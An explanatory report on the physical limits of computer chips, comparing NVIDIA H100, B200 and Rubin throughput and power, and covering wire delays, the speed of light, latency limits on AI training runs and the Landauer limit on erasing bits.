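# Physical limits on the speed and efficiency of computer chips, and the room for more efficient and lighter computing hardware

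## What sets how much computing a chip can do

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries billions of electrical switches and the metal wires between them. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for drawing images, now do most of the arithmetic in training and running artificial intelligence models. Physics limits what any chip can do, because signals cannot cross it faster than light and some steps of a computation must release a minimum amount of heat. How much more computing people could get from a given amount of electricity, material and money depends on how far today's chips are from those limits, and on the cost and weight of the hardware around the chips.

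### From switches to arithmetic

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, turns the current between two other terminals on or off. In CMOS, the standard way of building digital chips, transistors work in complementary pairs. One transistor connects an output to the supply voltage, the other connects it to ground, and only one of them conducts at a time. A high voltage on the output stands for a 1 and a low voltage for a 0. A circuit that checks whether two inputs are both 1 takes a few pairs, and one that multiplies two numbers takes hundreds or thousands.

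Factories print these circuits on silicon wafers and cut the wafers into rectangles called dies. The printing machine can expose only about 800 square millimetres at once, so a single die cannot easily be larger than that. Designers who want more silicon put several dies side by side in one package, and NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, now sells two dies as one GPU. "Chip" here means the whole package. Many layers of metal wire run above the transistors and carry signals across the die. Sending a signal along a longer wire takes more time and energy.

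A clock synchronizes the chip's circuits. In each clock cycle, which lasts half a nanosecond at 2 GHz, signals have to pass through a stretch of circuitry and settle. AI chips mostly multiply pairs of numbers and add each product to a running total, because neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single multiplication or addition, so each multiply-add counts as two FLOPs.

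A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it can do per clock cycle times the number of cycles per second. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) gives the numbers for Rubin, NVIDIA's newest GPU, which has 224 copies of a processing block that can each do 32,768 multiply-adds per cycle on 4-bit numbers. The clock runs at 2.38 GHz. Counting each multiply-add as two operations, the peak is 224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38 × 10⁹, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is 35 petaFLOP/s (PFLOP/s, 10¹⁵ operations per second). The previous generation, Blackwell, has 160 blocks of half that width at 1.90 GHz and reaches 10 PFLOP/s. Most of the 3.5-fold gain came from doing more operations per cycle, and the faster clock contributed a factor of only 1.25. Real programs run below these peaks, often because the arithmetic units are waiting for numbers to arrive from memory.

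The count also depends on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number. FP16 uses 16 bits, with one for the sign, five for the exponent (the power of two that scales the number) and ten for the digits. FP4 has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the digits, so its largest value is 6 and the next largest is 4. NVIDIA's variant, NVFP4, makes this coarse scale usable by giving each group of 16 numbers its own scaling factor (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*). Shorter numbers take less memory and fewer wires. They also need much smaller multipliers, because every digit of one number has to be multiplied by every digit of the other. According to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI chips, developers have been moving to shorter formats, with some loss of precision.

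### Why the energy leaves as heat

Nearly all the energy that goes into a chip has to come out as heat, because energy cannot vanish and little of it leaves the chip or stays there in any other form. Unlike an electric motor, which turns much of its energy into motion, a chip does no mechanical work. The bits it stores hold a negligible amount of energy, and its results leave as faint signals along a cable or fibre.

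A chip loses energy each time a wire changes from 0 to 1 and back. The wire and the gates attached to it behave like a small capacitor, a store of electric charge, with capacitance C. Raising the wire to the supply voltage V draws CV² of energy from the supply. Half of that, ½CV², is stored on the wire, and the other half heats the transistor that let the charge through. When the wire goes back to 0, a second transistor drains the charge to ground, and the stored half also becomes heat. A wire a tenth of a millimetre long has a capacitance of very roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ farads, so at 0.7 volts one round trip uses about 10⁻¹⁴ joules. This is a tiny amount, but it adds up when billions of wires switch billions of times a second.

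For the chip as a whole, the power spent on switching is

P ≈ α × C × V² × f

where C is now the capacitance of all the wires and gates together, f the clock frequency and α the share of that capacitance that goes through a round trip in an average cycle. Some current also leaks through transistors that are nominally off. This loss follows from how CMOS circuits move charge, and is a separate matter from the Landauer limit, the thermodynamic minimum for erasing a bit.

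Transistors switch faster at a higher voltage, so an operator who wants a faster clock usually has to raise V along with f. By the formula, power then rises more steeply than speed. All of that power becomes heat that has to be removed. Lenovo rates its rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at 135 kW, more heat than fifty domestic kettles produce, and cools it with both air and liquid.

### Two identities and two routes

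The computing that a machine delivers is its energy efficiency times its power: FLOP/s = FLOP/J × watts. Dividing both sides by the mass of the hardware gives the first identity:

**Compute per kilogram = FLOP/J × specific power**

Specific power is the electrical power that each kilogram of hardware uses, in watts per kilogram. The second identity brings in money:

**Hardware cost per FLOP/s = price per kilogram ÷ compute per kilogram**

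A hypothetical server weighs 100 kg, costs $500,000, draws 10 kW and does 20 PFLOP/s. Its efficiency is 2 × 10¹² FLOP/J and its specific power is 100 W/kg. Multiplying these gives 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per kilogram. At $5,000 per kilogram, each teraFLOP/s (10¹² operations per second) costs $25.

One way to get more computing is to raise efficiency, the number of operations per joule. If engineers double the server's efficiency without changing its mass, power or price, it does twice as much computing with the same electricity. Its compute per kilogram also doubles, and its hardware cost halves to $12.50 per teraFLOP/s.

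Higher efficiency increases computing per kilogram by the same factor only if each kilogram still uses as many watts as before. An operator can also raise efficiency by lowering the voltage and slowing the clock, but this reduces the computing done per kilogram even as it increases the computing done per joule.

The other route is to make computing cheaper per kilogram of hardware, with efficiency unchanged. A manufacturer could make the same hardware for less money per kilogram, or pack the same power into less mass. Reducing mass saves money only if the price also falls. Removing 50 kg of steel from the imaginary server while keeping its price at $500,000 would double both its compute per kilogram and its price per kilogram, so a teraFLOP/s would still cost $25. The second identity is true by definition, since the kilograms cancel, but it is informative when there is an independent reason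 to expect a certain price per kilogram, such as the price of other mass-produced machinery.

Hardware deserves separate treatment because it accounts for so much of the cost of computing. Ibarra and colleagues put the full cost of owning and running a Rubin GPU, including its share of the data centre, at $3.57 an hour. If the GPU and its supporting equipment draw 2.5 kW and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (an assumed price), the electricity costs 25 cents an hour, so making it free would cut the total by only about 7%. Efficiency is worth more than this, because the size of the cooling plant and power equipment also depends on how much power the chips draw.

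### Three reference chips

Three NVIDIA GPUs, released two years apart, serve as reference points. Throughput is the peak for one chip, in dense PFLOP/s.

| Chip | Year | Transistors | Die area | Power | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 814 mm² (one die) | 700 W | 0.99 | 1.98 | not supported |
| B200 | 2024 | 208 billion | about 1,600 mm² (two dies) | 1,000 W | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
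| Rubin | 2026 | 336 billion | about 1,600 mm² (two dies) | 1,800–2,300 W | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |

The H100 row uses NVIDIA's specification for the server version of the chip. The transistor counts for the other two chips come from NVIDIA's *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* (2026). Their die areas are approximate. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* gives around 800 mm² for each Rubin die, the largest area a factory can print in one piece, and Chu and colleagues describe Blackwell as having the same basic layout.

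Rubin is the newest NVIDIA GPU on the market in December 2026. Ian Buck, an NVIDIA vice-president, said on 1 December that the company was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so that is more than 72,000 GPUs a month. Its successor, Rubin Ultra, was due in 2027, but the new racks meant for it are rumoured to be delayed until 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

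**Dense and sparse.** Vendors often quote a higher throughput than the one in the table because they count operations on zeros that the chip skips. In the usual scheme, 2:4 sparsity, two of every four numbers are zero, and skipping them halves the computing time. The dense figure in the table counts only operations that the chip carries out, so it does not depend on how many of the numbers are zero.

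NVIDIA's 2025 carbon-footprint summary for a board of eight B200s, for example, lists 144 PFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity. Halving that and dividing by eight gives the 9 in the table. For Rubin, NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet marks the 35 PFLOP/s in FP4 as dense, along with the FP8 and FP16 figures. The better-known figure of 50 PFLOP/s, which NVIDIA labels "inference" (running a finished model), is sparse.

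The distinction changes the size of the claimed progress. When NVIDIA launched Rubin in January, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) passed on the claim of a fivefold gain over Blackwell. That sets Rubin's 50 sparse PFLOP/s against 10 dense ones. Dense against dense, the gain is 3.5-fold. (The 10 belongs to the GB200 version of Blackwell, which can draw up to 1,200 W per GPU by Sun's account. The plain B200 manages 9.)

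It is still unclear whether chips will reach their sparse figures in real work. NVIDIA's earlier chips applied sparsity to a model's weights, the numbers it has learned. According to Ibarra and colleagues, nobody used the feature because developers had to prune and retrain their models first. Rubin applies sparsity to the intermediate results while the model runs, with no retraining. In July 2026, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out that NVIDIA had released no data on how this affects accuracy. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA presented benchmarks at the Hot Chips conference a month later, and that sparse results stayed close to dense ones in these tests, which NVIDIA ran itself.

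**Power.** Chu and colleagues report that the Rubin GPU has two default power settings, which can be switched in software. NVIDIA regards 1,800 W as the setting with the best performance per watt, while 2,300 W gives the highest speed. This explains why published figures differ. The datasheet's comparisons are based on 1,800 W per GPU, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* relayed an analyst's report that NVIDIA had raised the rating from 1,800 to 2,300 W. The higher setting raises the whole rack's power by 20% and its speed by much less.

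NVIDIA does not say which of the two power settings Rubin's peak throughput applies to. Dividing the throughput by 2,300 W gives a cautious estimate of 1.7 × 10¹² FLOP/J in FP16, 7.6 × 10¹² in FP8 and 15 × 10¹² in FP4. Dividing by 1,800 W gives 2.2, 9.7 and 19 × 10¹², which probably overstates the chip's efficiency, since it is unlikely to hold its top clock speed at the lower setting. The B200 achieves 2.25, 4.5 and 9 × 10¹² in the same three formats, and the H100 achieves 1.4 × 10¹² in FP16 and 2.8 × 10¹² in FP8, but does not support FP4. Rubin is therefore about twice as efficient as the B200 in FP8, but in FP16 it is no more efficient and may be somewhat less so. The gain depends on the format because NVIDIA widened Rubin's arithmetic units only for FP8 and FP4.

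The rest of the server and the building's cooling also draw power. Gigabyte lists a server with eight Rubin GPUs at about 24 kW, or about 3,000 W per GPU, including the other processors and networking. Cooling the building adds to that. Yet NVIDIA's product page for the Rubin rack describes a 100 MW site with 40,000 GPUs, which leaves only 2,500 W for each GPU and its share of everything else at the site.

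The throughput on that page is consistent with the table. The site's 160 exaFLOP/s (160 × 10¹⁸) in FP16, divided by 40,000 chips, is 4 PFLOP/s per chip, and the dense FP8 and FP4 figures also match. The number of GPUs needs explaining, and a footnote attributes it to MaxLPS, a power-management system that NVIDIA describes in *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* (2026). MaxLPS lets an operator install up to 40% more GPUs on the same power supply by running them at more energy-efficient settings. The site figure appears to multiply each chip's peak speed by a number of chips that fit only if they run below full power, so the whole-site efficiency of 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/J in FP16 is best read as an upper bound.

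## How close chips are to the speed of light

Signals can't travel faster than light, so the length of a clock cycle limits how far a signal can travel before the next cycle begins. NVIDIA's H100 has 132 processing blocks, each of which performs 4,096 FP16 FLOPs per cycle, twice as many as a block in the older A100. Dividing the chip's 0.99 PFLOP/s by 132 × 4,096 gives a clock speed of 1.83 GHz, close to the figure of about 1.85 GHz in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*.

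At the H100's clock speed of 1.83 GHz, a cycle lasts 546 picoseconds (ps, 10⁻¹² seconds). Light in a vacuum takes 3.3 ps to travel a millimetre, so it covers 16 cm in one cycle. The H100's 814 mm² die would be about 2.9 cm wide if it were square, and light could cross it almost six times per cycle. At Rubin's clock speed of 2.38 GHz, light travels 12.6 cm per cycle, which is more than four times the width of one of Rubin's two dies.

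The real margin is smaller, because the wires lie in an insulator that slows electromagnetic waves. Light takes about 5 ps to travel 1 mm through silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, according to *Pulsed Current-Mode Signaling for Nearly Speed-of-Light Intrachip Communication* (Jose, Patounakis and Shepard, 2006), or about 6 ps according to *Lecture 4* (Harris, 1997), a set of course notes on fast chip design. Wires also run parallel to the edges of the die, so a signal between opposite corners travels along two sides, a total of 5.7 cm. At 6 ps/mm that takes about 340 ps, more than 60% of the H100's cycle. If every signal had to be able to reach every part of the die within one cycle, the clock could not be twice as fast, even with perfect wires.

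### Why real wires are slower

Chip wires are thin enough that their electrical resistance matters. To change the voltage at the far end of a wire, charge has to flow through the wire's resistance and fill its capacitance. A wire of twice the length has twice the resistance and twice the capacitance, so the change takes four times as long. If r and c are the resistance and capacitance per millimetre and L is the length, the delay is roughly

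T ≈ ½ × r × c × L²

The factor of one half is there because the charge that fills the near part of the wire passes through only a little of the resistance. Harris gives typical values of about 0.2 picofarads of capacitance per millimetre of wire and, for a thin metal layer, a resistance of 0.07 ohms per square. Assuming a width of half a micrometre, the wire has a resistance of 140 ohms per millimetre. Its delay is 14 ps over one millimetre but 1,400 ps over a centimetre, which is two and a half clock cycles of the H100.

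Designers get around the square by cutting the wire into pieces. At each cut they place a repeater, a small amplifier that restores the signal and drives the next piece. Halving the wire leaves two pieces that each take a quarter of the original time, so the wire delay falls by half, and the repeater adds a delay of its own. For n pieces and a repeater delay t, the total is

T ≈ ½ × r × c × L² ÷ n + n × t

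More pieces reduce the first term and increase the second. The best choice of n gives T ≈ L × √(2 × r × c × t), which grows only in proportion to the length. For the wire above and a repeater delay of 50 ps (again assumed), this gives about 53 ps/mm. The formula ignores some interaction between repeater and wire, but the result is close to Harris's value for the 0.4-micrometre technology of the time, which is about 50 ps/mm with a repeater every 2.5 mm. At that delay, a signal travels at roughly an eighth of the speed of light in the insulator.

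The formula also explains why shrinking transistors has not made long wires much faster. Smaller transistors make faster repeaters, which lowers t, but the wires shrink too, which raises r. *On-Chip Optical Interconnect for Reduced Delay Uncertainty* projected that the two effects would nearly cancel, giving a delay of 20 to 22 ps/mm in every manufacturing generation from 90 nm to 22 nm, on wires seven times the minimum width and with the best arrangement of repeaters. At 20 ps/mm, a signal covers 27 mm in one H100 cycle, slightly less than the die's width of about 29 mm, and a trip between opposite corners takes more than two cycles.

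Most traffic on a modern chip moves even more slowly than this. In Communications of the ACM in 2022, William Dally of NVIDIA gave a delay of 400 ps to move two 32-bit numbers one millimetre, and 16 ns to move them between opposite corners of a 400 mm² chip. At that speed a signal covers 1.4 mm per H100 cycle and needs about 21 cycles to cross the die from edge to edge. Dally gives no wire dimensions, but a likely reason for the twentyfold gap is that Chen and colleagues chose wires and repeaters purely for speed. Wide wires take up space that many narrow ones could use, and fast repeaters use area and power. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) puts repeaters at 50 to 80% of all the logic gates in high-performance chips.

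Outside the chip, where conductors are thick and have little resistance, Dally puts the delay at 6 nanoseconds per metre. A signal can therefore travel a metre along a cable in the time it takes to cross 15 mm of silicon. Wires also cause most of the delay in reading on-chip memory. In the same article, reading 64 bits from a 256-megabyte memory takes 12.3 nanoseconds, and the signals spend 12 of those travelling there and back.

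The longest quoted wire delay comes from Rado Danilak, chief executive of the processor start-up Tachyum, who said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Slower Metal Bogs Down SoC Performance* that the delay over a millimetre of wire had risen from about 100 ps to 1,200 ps in some 20 years. Tachyum was promoting a processor designed around slow wires, so Danilak had a reason to pick a dramatic figure. The figure is also for wires that no designer would run for a millimetre. The slowdown is worst in the lowest metal layers, where an engineer at the design-software company Cadence said that signals can travel only three or four cell-widths, a cell being a small block of a few gates. Longer connections use thicker wires higher in the stack, which has up to 16 layers in a 5 nm process. If Danilak's 1,200 ps is for a bare wire without repeaters, delay grows with the square of length, so the delay over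 a hundredth of a millimetre would be only about 0.1 ps.

Published delays per millimetre for 2025 and 2026 processes are hard to find. The trend is unlikely to have reversed, since thinner wires still have more resistance. Similarly, Shalf (2025) writes in *Codesign for Energy Efficient Computing* that shrinking improves the energy efficiency of transistors but not of wires.

### Wires that come close to light speed

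Slow wires are partly a design choice. The square law applies to signals that change slowly. When the voltage changes fast enough, the wire's resistance matters less than its inductance, which is its magnetic opposition to changes in current, and the signal travels as a wave, much as it does in a cable. An ordinary digital pulse contains a mixture of frequencies, and the low ones travel more slowly than the high ones, so the pulse spreads into the next bit.

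In 2002, Chang, Yue and Wong of Stanford reported in *Near Speed-of-Light On-Chip Electrical Interconnect* that they had sent a signal along a 20 mm aluminium wire in 278 ps, which they gave as half the speed of light in silicon dioxide. They used an ordinary 0.18-micrometre CMOS process. Chang and Wong described the design in Semiconductor Digest's *Near speed-of-light velocities for on-chip transmission of electrical signals* (2003), where they gave a time of 283 ps, including the transmitter and receiver. They avoided the slow components of the signal by loading the data onto a 7.5 GHz carrier wave, as a radio station does, so that nearly all of the signal lay at frequencies where the wire acts as a waveguide. In their simulations, an ordinary minimum-width wire with repeaters took 1,350 ps, almost five times as long.

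The line's delay works out at 14 ps/mm, so signals travel at about a quarter of the speed of light in a vacuum. That is a little over a third of the speed of light in the silicon dioxide insulator, using Jose and colleagues' figure of 5 ps/mm. Reaching this speed took a lot of space and energy. The signal wire was 16 micrometres wide, enough room for about 18 minimum-width wires and the gaps between them. The link drew 16.1 milliwatts to carry 2 gigabits per second, or 8 picojoules per bit.

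Jose and colleagues criticised the carrier because it uses a lot of power and needs a frequency far above the data rate. They instead sent sharp pulses of current, which contain mostly high frequencies without needing a carrier. Their test link carried 8 gigabits per second over 3 mm, and a pulse covered the distance in under 20 ps. But the circuits at the two ends had to line up the bits for sending and sort them again on arrival, so the whole system took two cycles of a 1 GHz clock, or 2,000 ps. Over a few millimetres, this overhead is much larger than the time saved on the wire. Longer lines would gain more from fast propagation, but the pulses weaken with distance, so the drivers need more current.

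The circuits at the ends of an optical link also add delay. Chen and colleagues project that a pulse of light takes 49 ps to cross a centimetre of on-chip waveguide, but that converting an electrical signal to light and back adds another 49 ps, even in the most advanced process they considered.

| Path | Delay per mm | Distance in one H100 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Light in a vacuum | 3.3 ps | 164 mm |
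| Light in silicon dioxide | 5–6 ps | 91–109 mm |
| Stanford line, 2002 (Chang and colleagues) | 14 ps | 39 mm |
| Wide wires with repeaters, projected (Chen and colleagues) | 20–22 ps | 25–27 mm |
| Wires with repeaters, 1997 (Harris) | 50 ps | 11 mm |
| On-chip data movement, 2022 (Dally) | 400 ps | 1.4 mm |
| Finest wires, 5 nm era (Semiconductor Engineering) | 1,200 ps | under 1 mm |

Chips can work with such slow wires because most signals do not have to arrive within one clock cycle. Designers place registers, small stores that hold a value until the next cycle, at intervals along a long route. A number then takes many cycles to arrive, but a new one can enter the route every cycle, so the delay does not reduce the amount of data delivered per second. Large chips also have networks that pass data between blocks in packets, and some chips run distant regions on separate clocks.

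NVIDIA's H100 links each group of neighboring processing blocks through a private network, which lets them exchange data about seven times faster than through main memory. The chip also fetches data in the background while its arithmetic units work on something else, so a signal's travel time slows the computation only when the next step needs that signal to start. This suits matrix multiplication, which consists of huge numbers of independent multiplications.

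### Heat stopped the clock first

Processor clock speeds rose from megahertz to gigahertz over three decades, then levelled off. Perkowitz, in *The physics of novel computation*, says they have stayed at 3 to 5 GHz since the early 2000s because chips could not easily shed heat. According to Markov, industry forecasters initially predicted 10 GHz processors for the 45 nm generation, which in practice ran at 3 to 4 GHz. Chen and colleagues projected that a signal would take 318 ps, or 12 clock cycles, to cross a centimetre in 2016, which implies a clock well above 30 GHz.

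For a long time, each generation of transistors was smaller, had less capacitance and ran at a lower voltage. Switching power grows with capacitance and with the square of the voltage, so reducing both allowed a higher frequency without more heat per square millimetre. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the early 2000s when the voltage stopped falling. A transistor needs a supply voltage comfortably above the threshold at which it turns on, and lowering that threshold makes it leak more current when it is off. After that, packing in more transistors and running them faster produced more heat from the same area. Markov recounts that Intel abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because its power density required awkward cooling.

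The speed of light was not yet the limit. A 4 GHz cycle lasts 250 ps, in which light in silicon dioxide travels at least 4 cm, and the chip that Chen and colleagues took as typical was 1.8 cm along an edge. Wires were more limiting, because at 20 ps/mm a signal would have travelled only 12.5 mm in a cycle, less than the chip's width. Registers along the route could deal with this, though they would add some delay, but there was no comparable remedy for the heat.

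Manufacturers turned to parallel processing instead. If the work divides cleanly, two processor cores at half speed can do as much as one at full speed, and they can run at a lower voltage. GPUs take this furthest, with thousands of arithmetic units running at about 2 GHz, half the clock speed of a fast desktop processor.

If the H100's clock ran ten times faster, at 18.3 GHz, each cycle would last 55 ps. In that time, light would travel 16 mm in a vacuum, just over half the width of the die, and about 9 mm in the insulator. A signal on the fast wires that Chen and colleagues projected would travel 2.7 mm, so a region that has to communicate from edge to edge in one cycle could occupy less than 1% of the die. At Dally's signal delay of 400 ps/mm, the region would be 0.14 mm across. A 32-bit addition takes 150 ps by Dally's figures, so designers would have to spread it over three cycles. Splitting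 operations across more cycles requires many more registers, which take up area and use power.

Power is a bigger obstacle to running a chip at ten times the frequency. At the same voltage, switching power would rise tenfold, to about 7 kW for an H100 die that now draws 700 W. This is a slight overestimate because it counts all of the H100's power as switching power. Transistors would need a higher voltage to switch that fast. On the optimistic assumption that 50% more would be enough, power would rise by a further factor of 1.5², to about 16 kW.

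A designer could hold the power at 700 W by making the circuit smaller. At the same voltage, a tenth of the circuit running at ten times the clock speed does the same number of operations per second. With 50% more voltage, the circuit has to shrink 22-fold and throughput falls by more than half. The faster chip is therefore no more efficient in FLOP/J, and probably less. It could save silicon, since each square millimetre would do more operations per second, and its specific power, in the terms of the first identity, would rise. But the 700 W would then come from 80 mm² or less, which is more than 8 W per square millimetre, and the chip would need cooling that could remove that much heat.

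### When steps have to wait for each other

A much faster clock would still be valuable for work that cannot run in parallel. Markov describes a 1988 result by the computer scientist David Fisher showing that a finite signal speed limits even an unlimited number of processors. Suppose the processors fill a flat grid and a signal crosses one processor per step. After t steps, a result can depend only on processors within a distance of t. There are about t² of these, and each has done at most t operations, so the result draws on at most about t³ operations. A computation that needs T operations to produce one result therefore takes at least about T^(1/3) steps. In a three-dimensional grid, the minimum is about T^(1/4). For 10¹² operations, that means around 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a solid block, which is one reason to stack chips.

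The bound leaves out constant factors, and many computations are far from being limited by it because they produce millions of largely independent results. Training an AI model is a mixed case because the work within each step is easy to split among processors, but the steps must run one after another and the processors fill a building.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the speed of light as "now a key bottleneck" in connecting AI chips closely, and says the company's Fairwater data centres are designed to pack them as densely as possible. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* says the Wisconsin building has two storeys so that racks can connect to others above and below them over shorter distances. At 6 nanoseconds per metre, a 100-metre cable adds 0.6 microseconds (µs) to every message.

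How much that matters depends on what else delays a message. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) put the latency of a single message over InfiniBand, a fast network for linking servers, at about 1 µs, and that of an all-reduce, in which chips add up their partial results and share the total, at about 10 µs for eight GPUs in the same server. A signal crosses a server in a few nanoseconds, so software, switches and memory account for almost all of the 10 µs. Distance accounts for more of the delay between racks and most of it between cities. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes dedicated fibre between two sites roughly 1,000 km apart, a distance that light in fibre takes about 5,000 µs to cover.

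### How latency limits training runs

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run could get before delays of this kind made it impossible, however many GPUs a developer bought. During training, a model processes text in batches of tokens (words or parts of words). After each batch, the computers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers it learns. The next batch needs the adjusted model, so the updates must happen one after another. Within each update, the model's layers must also run in order, because each layer needs the output of the one before it.

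With the values that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use as their base case, the argument runs as follows.

1. A matrix multiplication and the communication that goes with it take at least 9 µs. The pair measured a floor of about 4.5 µs for the multiplication alone on an A100 GPU, however small the matrices, and allowed a similar time for the network.
2. The model has 100 layers with two multiplications each. The computation passes through them once forwards and once backwards, so each update contains 400 multiplications in sequence and takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
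3. Three months contain about 7.8 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion updates.
4. Each batch holds 4 million tokens, so the run can process at most about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
5. By the Chinchilla rule, a widely used guide to spending training compute well, a model should see about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest model that fits therefore has about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
6. Training takes 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, which gives a total of about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

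The number of parameters and the number of tokens both grow in proportion to the number of updates, so the limit depends on the square of the time available and the inverse square of the delay. Doubling the length of the run to six months would therefore quadruple the limit. Squaring also magnifies errors, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the estimate good only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

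At 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, most of the hardware would be idle most of the time. To keep it busy, many small portions of a batch must pass through the layers one behind another, as on an assembly line, which makes each update take longer. With these longer updates, latency starts to waste hardware at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a ninth of the absolute limit.

Moving data becomes a bottleneck long before the latency limit. As developers spread a model over more GPUs, each GPU gets a smaller block of the calculation, and smaller blocks need more data per operation. An H100 working in FP8 cannot read data from its memory fast enough to stay busy if its matrices are smaller than about 900 by 900. Traffic between GPUs grows in a similar way. In the full simulation, H100 clusters began to lose efficiency at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 100 times the largest run at the time of the paper. Developers can go beyond this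 point by buying more GPUs, because the loss is gradual and each extra GPU still adds some speed until the run reaches the latency limit.

In 2024, training was far from that point. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a typical multiplication took 1 to 10 milliseconds on each GPU, at least 100 times the 9 µs floor. Electricity supply would probably limit training before latency did. Finishing 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in three months takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, which is the dense FP8 peak of more than 160 million Rubin GPUs. At 2,500 W each, they would draw about 400 GW, roughly four times the average load that Perkowitz gives for all the world's data centres in 2030. This assumes the GPUs run at full speed, which they could not do at the latency limit.

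Most of the 9 µs is overhead from starting calculations, reading memory and passing messages through switches, which engineers can reduce. The speed of light accounts for little of it, since light would travel 2.7 km in a vacuum in that time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph regard a tenfold reduction, to 0.9 µs, as about the most that technology like today's would allow, because a single memory access takes a good part of that. A tenfold reduction would raise the latency limits a hundredfold, but it would do little for the earlier bottleneck unless the network also improved. In their simulations, cutting all delays tenfold moved the point where H100 clusters lose efficiency from 2 × 10²⁸ to 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Connecting every GPU at the speed of NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range link, moved it to 4 × 10²⁹, and making both changes moved it to 5 × 10³¹.

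The most important assumption is the batch size. Larger batches shorten the chain because the same amount of text takes fewer updates, but they help only up to a point, called the critical batch size. Each batch gives an estimate of the best adjustment to the model, and once that estimate is precise enough, adding more tokens to the batch helps little. Better models can use larger batches because their remaining errors are subtler and take more data to detect.

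It is uncertain how fast the critical batch size grows with training compute. In the base case, it grows as compute to the power 1/6, an exponent Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived from a theory of noise in training and the Chinchilla results. A thousandfold larger run could then use batches about three times as large. The number of layers grows at nearly the same rate, so the two effects roughly cancel, which is why the calculation above could keep both fixed. However, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an exponent of 0.33 from its own models, which would make the larger run's batches ten times as large. If this exponent held at larger scales, the absolute limit would rise from about 2 × 10³¹ to 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and the point where H100 clusters lose efficiency would rise from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³. A run at the higher absolute limit would use more energy than the world consumes in a year,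 so latency would no longer be a practical concern.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the faster growth "rather optimistic". Many of DeepSeek's models were smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends for the amount of text they were trained on, so the exponent may not apply to models that follow the rule. Developers who train small models on extra text to reduce running costs also need more updates for the same compute, so they would reach the latency limit sooner.

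## The least energy a computation can use

Heat stopped clock speeds from rising long before they reached the limit set by the speed of light. In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated that any machine, whatever it is made of, must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit of information it erases, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ J per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693.

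### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, illustrate the principle with a memory that consists of a cylinder and a single gas particle. A particle in the top half stands for 1, and one in the bottom half for 0. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, which a piston can do by moving down slowly until only the bottom half remains. The particle keeps bouncing off the piston, and by the ideal gas law it exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume open to it. Pushing against this pressure until the volume has halved takes work of

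W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

The particle is no hotter at the end than at the start, so all of this work has passed into the surroundings as heat.

The same result holds for any kind of memory. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely states a system could be in, so resetting a bit that could be 0 or 1 to a definite 0 lowers its entropy from k ln 2 to zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy, which at temperature T means absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat. Frank (2002), in *Physical Limits of Computing*, traces this back to the reversibility of physics. In a closed system, two different starting states never lead to the same final state. If the memory ends at 0 either way, the difference between the two starting states must be preserved in the motion of the surrounding molecules.

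At 300 K, about room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit erased. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Steps that lose no information have no such minimum. In principle, flipping a bit need not use any energy, because a second flip restores its original value. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, loses information because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. Two random inputs hold 2 bits of information, but the output holds only 0.81 bits because it is 0 three times out of four. The gate therefore loses 1.19 bits.

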